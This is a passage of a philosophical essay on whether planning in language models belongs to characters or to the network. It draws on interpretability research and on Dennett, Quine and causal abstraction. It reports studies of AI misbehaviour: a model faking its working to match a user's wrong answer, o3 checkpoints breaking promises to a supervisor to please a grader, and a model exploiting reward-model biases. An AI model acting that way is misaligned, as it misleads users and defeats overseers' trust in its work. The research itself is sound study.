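Another of their examples looks more like a conflict. The user asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one.

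Here a later result shaped an earlier step, as in latent planning, while the text presented the Assistant as calculating forwards. Agreement with the user guided the working, but this needn't be the aim of a second agent behind the Assistant. A single person can pretend to check a friend's sum while adjusting the working to flatter him, and not mention that motive.

### Pleasing the grader

The strongest evidence for an aim that conflicts with the Assistant's official one comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do the tasks well, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards good work.

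Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They used checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

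Contrasting the grader with someone else was important because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model might have inferred that users shared it and followed it to serve them. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

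| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and tested four checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

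Højmark and colleagues used the reverse test described above. They kept the request and the supervisor the same and used extra training to change only the model's beliefs about who wanted what, and its behaviour changed too. If the Assistant is the honest helper that the developers intended, then something else was guiding much of the text by late in training. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from one training run of one family of models and mostly from short tasks, and that the extra training could have altered more than the intended beliefs.

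The result still doesn't establish that the aim belongs to the network rather than to a character. Reinforcement learning may have turned the Assistant into someone who cares about scores, as some students care about grades. One written chain of reasoning from the late checkpoint includes the remark that "as ChatGPT, we must produce code that would score well". The speaker identifies with the chatbot and wants the score, but the researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it can't settle the matter. Marks and colleagues also think it is unclear whether models treat such reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps to produce the Assistant's behaviour.

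To find out, researchers would also have to make the model write as other speakers. If a late checkpoint served the grader even when writing the user's messages, a villain's threats, and a poet's couplets, an aim behind all the characters would become a much better explanation. If it did so only when writing as the Assistant, the aim would seem to belong to the Assistant. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model in a specified range of situations, so their claim doesn't depend on the answer.

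An earlier experiment comes closer to this comparison. Researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, which supposedly included giving higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The researchers who studied the carrot couplet then examined this model's features. One feature, which represented these biases, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same messages without the conversation format. Suppressing features of this kind cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

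In that model, the aim of pleasing the scorer had apparently become part of the Assistant. Comparing conversations with plain text doesn't fully separate the Assistant from its setting, because the conversational format might activate the feature whoever is speaking. But it shows that an aim instilled by training can be attached to one kind of text and largely absent from another, whereas we would expect a goal that the network pursues behind every character to appear in both.

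Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, has an internal representation of graders, and that steering against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This kind of state could serve as an aim of the network's own in a causal model, but researchers would still need to test whether it has the same effect on the words of other characters.

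### Traits that researchers can measure and change

These tests would be easier if researchers could alter a character's wishes directly instead of rewriting the story. They can already do something like this for character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) recorded the activations of two small open models during evil responses and during ordinary ones. The difference between the two is a "persona vector" for evil. Adding it to the activations made the models talk about unethical acts. The paper found similar vectors for flattery and for making things up.

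The persona vector is active before the response begins, and its strength predicts how much the response will show the trait. This is the closest research on traits has come to latent planning. But the vector is more like a mood than a plan, because it makes a kind of response more likely without representing any particular outcome.

*The Assistant Axis* does something similar for whole characters. Its researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Steering a model away from the Assistant's end made it more likely to take on another character completely. Strong steering often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

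In the one model that could be compared with its base version, the main directions of variation between characters were nearly identical before and after post-training. So this network represented differences between characters before it was trained to play the Assistant. In experiments on base models, the axis favoured people such as consultants and coaches.

Character traits are not the same as wishes, and Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for wishes more directly in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma-3-27B thousands of pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how much it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict these scores from its activations. The direction the probe found, which they call a preference vector, also affects choices. When they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the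 other, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign.

The vector's scores depended on which character the model was playing. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones for the default Assistant, but harmful tasks scored higher when a prompt told the model to be a cruel man called Damien Kross. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text showed no such reversal, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain it. Steering along the Assistant's vector also controlled the choices of the six other characters that Gilg and colleagues tested, including a mathematician and a slacker.

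This looks like a shared mechanism that different characters use to prefer different things. If so, the network can have a single mechanism for preferring without having a single set of preferences.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent behind all the characters. If the Assistant's preferences underlay every character's, a probe trained on one character and applied to another should make predictions that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. The predictions leaned instead towards the preferences of the character the probe was trained on. After allowing for this, they leaned no more towards the Assistant than towards several other characters, and they leaned slightly more towards the mathematician than towards the Assistant.

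That counts against a hidden agent with the Assistant's tastes. It is weaker evidence against one whose aims differ from those of every tested character, or whose aims rarely affect a choice between everyday tasks. The shared mechanism may also not be general. When the researchers trained a larger Qwen model to be a sadist, instead of prompting it to be one, a probe for the default Assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences. Steering also failed to produce a similar effect in that family of models.

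### From a wish to a rhyme

None of these studies connects a character's traits or preferences with the features for a planned word. Hanna and Ameisen, Ma and Rui, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* all study planning by starting from the upcoming word, and none of them includes a variable for what the speaker wants.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer by looking for internal representations of goals while models carry out multi-step coding tasks. Drawing on Bratman, it requires a goal to be present before the action starts, persist during it, and allow different means in different circumstances. These criteria demand more than the presence of a feature for "rabbit" at the newline. But they concern how a goal works, so a goal could meet all of them whether it belonged to a character or to the network.

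Researchers already have the tools to combine the two kinds of work. They could ask the model to complete the same couplet about the carrot, once as Damien Kross and once as a kindly vet. If Kross's line ended with a trap and the vet's with a rabbit, they could add the preference vector to one of these endings, or subtract it, before the second line began. If the features at the newline changed, and then the wording, this would link the character's preferences to the network's plans.

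The Assistant might interfere with such an experiment. *The Assistant Axis* reports that "poet" was among the roles least like the default Assistant in two of the three models studied. It also introduces a way to keep activations within a chosen range along the axis, which stops a model from drifting out of character. If moving the activations along the axis changed the planned rhyme while the poet's wishes in the story stayed the same, the Assistant would be influencing the poet's lines, as it may have influenced the user's coin.

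## Whether there is a fact about which mind did the planning

Experiments could show whether a poet's wishes change the planned rhyme. But someone might know the results of every such experiment and still feel that nobody had answered whether the plan was the poet's or the predictor's. That feeling can have several causes, and not all of them mean that there is no fact to find.

### Four ways to lack an answer

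Sometimes we don't know whether a writer planned ahead. When Shakespeare wrote "sake" for Juliet, he may already have had "take" in mind for Romeo. He left no notes, so nobody is likely to find out, but he presumably knew at the time.

Sometimes the words are vague. Suppose a woman has looked up trains to Edinburgh and told a friend that she might go in May, but hasn't bought a ticket. Even if she told us everything she has thought and done about the trip, we might still hesitate to say whether she plans to go, because nobody has settled how firm an intention must be before it counts as a plan. We could stipulate a stricter meaning, as Hanna and Ameisen did for language models, but that wouldn't teach us anything about her.

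A question can also rest on what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way all these things are organised. Someone would make the same mistake if they watched a committee choose a date, a venue and speakers for a conference and then asked when it would start planning.

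Rival answers may also be equally good even when all the facts are known. Tom goes for a walk most evenings and often ends up in the pub. His sister thinks he plans to go to the pub and sometimes talks himself out of it. His neighbour thinks he plans only to walk and sometimes gives in to temptation. They count different evenings as lapses, but they predict his evenings about equally well. If nothing Tom says, feels or has in his brain favours either account, there may be no fact about which plan he had. A sharper definition of "plan" wouldn't help, because he has a definite plan on both accounts.

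### Patterns in dots and in people

Whether cases like Tom's are possible depends on what it takes to have a plan. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considers pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars, but it gets some of the dots wrong at random. You could send such a picture to a friend by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

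How much shorter the description is depends on the noise. If the program gets each dot wrong with probability q, listing the exceptions takes about 900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). With one dot in a hundred wrong, that is about 73 bits. With one in four wrong, it is about 730, so mentioning the bars still shortens the description. With half of them wrong, it is 900, and the bars have disappeared from the data even though the same program made the picture.

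Dennett thinks that beliefs, desires and intentions are patterns of this kind in what people do. He also finds such patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. A big enough arrangement of cells could play chess. An observer could predict its moves from the intentional stance, as people do with chess computers, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

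The saving is similar for a language model. A reader who knows that the poet wants to rhyme can guess fairly well how each line will end without doing the model's matrix multiplications. By Dennett's standard, the poet's aim therefore has some claim to be real, at least if the poem is long enough that mentioning the aim makes the whole description shorter.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees plain bars with a lot of noise, while Brown finds some order in that noise and uses a more complicated description with fewer exceptions. Both may get rich by betting on the next dot.

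Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of what she believes and wants mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his failed prediction as one of the errors that any such account must allow for, as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Some interpretations are simply wrong, such as one that can be defended only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates. But if two accounts do equally well over the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which describes her real beliefs. He considers a similar dispute about which program a machine is running, where the two sides disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and writes that the question "has no answer."

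### Quine's rabbit

The idea comes from W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. Asking more questions wouldn't settle the meaning, because the linguist has to translate those too and can keep either reading by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact to make one of them correct.

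Donald Davidson accepted the thesis but thought it harmless. He compared rival translations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, in which the same temperature is written as 32 and 0. Dennett objects that this comparison makes the rivalry look too harmless in a case like Ella's, because Brown and Jones make different predictions about her, whereas switching between temperature scales never changes what is predicted.

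"The poet wants to rhyme" and "the predictor wants to portray a poet who wants to rhyme" are two accounts of the couplet that might lead to the same predictions about every text the network could write. Choosing between them would then be much like choosing a temperature scale, except that the second account adds another agent with a want and doesn't improve the predictions. If the accounts lead to different predictions, as they would if the predictor had some further aim, tests can favour one over the other. The couplet would resemble Ella's case only if each account did better on some texts and neither did better overall, and nobody has found that to be so.

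### Looking inside to break a tie

A realist about beliefs will say that Brown and Jones should settle their disagreement by looking inside Ella's head. As Dennett describes Jerry Fodor's position, beliefs are real only if the pattern we notice in people's behaviour is also present, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. If so, at most one of the two interpretations matches the structures in Ella's brain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes Davidson's interpreter, who works from behaviour, from David Lewis's, who works from all the physical facts about a person, so that internal mechanisms can help to determine what the person believes and wants. Researchers have abundant evidence of Lewis's kind about language models.

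One of Dennett's two replies is that a pattern can exist without a clean copy of it in whatever produces it. He made a second set of bars by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly dropping a tiny window onto the picture and making the dots inside it match the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, although no step specified where an edge should go. Similarly, someone's behaviour might show a definite intention that no single structure in the brain explicitly represents.

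In the other reply, Dennett grants that the details of the seconds before Ella pulled the trigger would have favoured Brown. He doesn't think this refutes Jones, because neither interpreter was working at that level of detail. This is a reasonable defence of Jones's overall picture of Ella, but a much less convincing answer to someone who wants to know what she intended in those seconds. "Rabbit" raises a question of that narrow kind, about one plan at one moment. The activations at the newline show that "habit" had been a candidate too, which readers could not establish from the finished couplet.

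Internal evidence can settle what the network was preparing to write. It can settle whose aim this served only if the rival answers imply different things about what is inside the network. We would expect to find "rabbit" represented at the newline whether the planner was a poet who wants a rhyme or a predictor that wants to portray such a poet.

### Two players and four minds

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, applies Dennett's standard to the closely related question of how many minds we should count when someone plays a character. Keeling and Street ask what follows if the standard is correct, without arguing that it is.

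They begin with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters in a shared story. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who can't bear to be interrupted, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who answers every question with a rambling speech on the meaning of life. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from her desire for order at court, but he could never predict it from the activity of Roberta's neurons, so the Queen looks like something with a mind.

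Keeling and Street nevertheless deny that the Queen has a mind, because a better account of the game includes only Roberta and Callum, who want to keep the story going and have beliefs about how their characters behave. This account needs only two minds, yet it predicts the moves as well as one that adds the Queen and the Bard. It also explains more. If the Queen does something absurdly out of character, Callum may stop the game to complain. His complaint makes sense as something he says to Roberta, and no fact about the Queen's wishes would explain it.

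In a conversation with a chatbot, the user is one obvious mind. Keeling and Street consider three explanations of why it also helps to think of the chatbot's character as wanting and believing things:

- The network has a mind and plays the character, as Roberta plays the Queen.
- The user imagines the character's mind, as Chuck does with Wilson, the volleyball he befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*.
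- The character has a mind of its own, and the network doesn't.

The volleyball comparison is the easier one to reject. Wilson does nothing unless something pushes it, so physics predicts its behaviour. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and the two men separately guessed at Wilson's moods, nothing Wilson did would make their guesses agree. A chatbot's character does respond to people, so if two users expect it to refuse a request and it complies, both will have to revise their view of it in the same way.

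Keeling and Street give two reasons against the idea that the network is like Roberta. First, several copies of a network, or even several different models, may produce one conversation, so there is no single performer. Second, outside conversations, networks with full post-training tend to write the kind of text that base models write, such as the notebook metadata that Claude Opus 4.6 produced when asked for a poem. Nobody would explain that metadata by what the network believes and wants. Keeling and Street conclude that the network is better understood through what its makers designed it to do, which leaves the character as the most plausible second mind.

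### Does the network have a mind after all?

The appeal to several copies is weak. Keeling and Street cite *The Princess Bride* to show that a character can survive a change of copy. In the story, one man after another takes the name of the Dread Pirate Roberts and keeps up his reputation. If near-identical copies can carry on one character, they could also carry on one mind behind all the characters, because any aim that training had fixed in the parameters would be present in every copy. The appeal is stronger when a service switches between different models.

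The evidence from outside conversations is stronger. A defender of a network mind could reply that a network that wanted to predict text would write exactly this sort of metadata, but anyone who knows that developers trained the network to continue documents already expects it. Crediting the network with that want therefore doesn't seem to improve on simpler explanations, as Dennett's standard requires. The coin tosses that favoured the Assistant's preferred task are more awkward, because a preference influenced text outside the Assistant's turns, though it was the sort of preference the Assistant has.

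Keeling and Street don't discuss planning, and finding a plan inside the network may not supply the evidence that was missing. The "rabbit" representation is a state of the network and a plan in the thin sense. Networks also prepare for "accountant" in sentences without a character who could be preparing for it.

This is evidence against the view that everything plan-like belongs to characters, but it is only weak evidence that the network has a mind. Roberta's wishes explain both what she does in the game and why she packs up the dice and goes home. A target word guides one line of verse and is then replaced by whatever the next line needs, so knowing it hardly helps us predict how the network will continue a different text.

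But the argument for characters doesn't automatically favour the poet. Keeling and Street concede that when a user types only "You are a pirate" and gets stock pirate phrases back, attributing a mind to the pirate may add nothing to an explanation based on the instruction and the network's training. A poet who exists for two lines is hardly more developed than that pirate. Keeling and Street also hold that a character's mind comes to exist only in an exchange with a user or another model, and a poet inside a story isn't talking to either.

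When the Assistant writes the story, the reasoning about Dungeons and Dragons counts against the poet having a separate mind, because the Assistant is in Roberta's position and the poet is in the Queen's. We can explain the couplet by saying that the Assistant wants to write a good story and has ideas about how poets talk, without adding a mind for the poet. By this reasoning, if any mind in the conversation planned "rabbit", it was the Assistant's.

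### Any algorithm in almost any network

Causal abstraction seemed to offer a stricter test than counting minds. A simple model, such as one in which a speaker's aim sets a target word and the target shapes the line, has to match the network under interventions as well as in ordinary use. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can become almost impossible to fail. If nothing limits how complicated the translation between the network and the simple model may be, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

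- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The translation uses a reversible function φ. Researchers apply φ to the activation from one input, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, and put the resulting activation back into the network. Each activation identifies its input, so one can choose a φ that extracts whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Every output has an activation that leads to it, so one can also choose φ so that φ⁻¹ returns an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. Such a φ carries out the algorithm's computation itself,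 so the match reveals very little about how the network computes its output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem can arise in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models had random parameters and couldn't do the task.

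For the couplet, a model in which the poet's aim sets the target and a model in which the predictor's aim sets it could both pass, given enough freedom in the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that on a loose enough definition, physical systems run programs that nobody would seriously attribute to them. The theorem presents a formal analogue of Quine's problem, with maps in place of translation manuals.

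### Which restrictions help

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and during training their success roughly followed the model's own. A method that detects how the model works should behave this way. But some networks may store information in ways that no linear map can capture, and Sutter and colleagues have no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

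Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, under which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are" next to it. They found a linear map that made a small language model appear to use this rule. One direction in the model's activations separated men from women, another affected whether the verb was singular or plural, and the map joined the two. Swapping the gender then changed the verb, although the model doesn't normally connect gender to verb number.

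A test of the poet's aim could go wrong in the same way. One direction might encode that a story is about a lover of rhyme, and an unrelated direction might change how a line ends. A map that combined the two would make it look as if the poet's love of rhyme controlled the couplet.

Removing what the map has found is a useful check. *Parasite Features* reports a linear map that appeared to locate the step of carrying the one when Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Interventions through this map changed the tens digit as expected. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence, rather than proof, that the model barely relied on those dimensions, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

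Another restriction requires each variable in the simple model to have its own place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under interventions, but that this agreement doesn't show where the network represents anything. A constructive abstraction specifies where by matching each variable in the simple model to a separate group of the network's variables, though some of the network's variables may be left over. This is usually too strict when applied to individual neurons, since networks tend to spread information across many of them.

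Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by how well it predicts new cases. They accept that even an extremely complicated map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they don't think it gives a good explanation. A child might be able to say whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and then compare those answers. If she has learned a general method, she should be able to do the same task with arrows. A good account of a network should also predict new cases correctly, and it is more likely to do so if its variables correspond to states that the network uses. The complicated maps for the mango sentences did badly on this test, because the match between the network and the algorithm largely disappeared when the sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training.

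By these standards, the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" is fairly good, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't train their transcoder to confirm a theory about planning, and their interventions usually worked in other poems too. There is no comparable evidence for a variable that represents the poet's aim or an aim of the predictor.

### What kind of answer the couplet lacks

If "the predictor" means a mechanism, then anyone who asks whether the poet or the predictor planned "rabbit" is making a category mistake by expecting two planners. Ryle's visitor makes a similar mistake when he sees the colleges and asks where the university is, as if it were another thing of the same kind. The cases differ in that the colleges are parts of the university, while the network isn't part of the poet.

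Which mind did the planning is a factual question if "the predictor" means an agent with an aim of its own. We currently have little reason to believe such an aim exists, but no experiment on the couplet rules it out. The uncertainty is mostly due to a lack of evidence, which further research could reduce.

It is vague whether the poet, a character who speaks two lines, has enough of a psychology to plan anything, just as it is vague whether the woman plans to go to Edinburgh. A longer story about the poet could make the answer clearer, but more measurements of the model at the newline couldn't.

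The indeterminacy Dennett describes fits the couplet least well. It would be easier to find in a chatbot's record over thousands of conversations. One observer might say that the Assistant wants to help people but sometimes flatters them, and another that it wants approval but is sometimes candid. If their predictions did equally well, and nothing in the network's activations favoured either account, there might be no fact about which of these plans the Assistant had been following.
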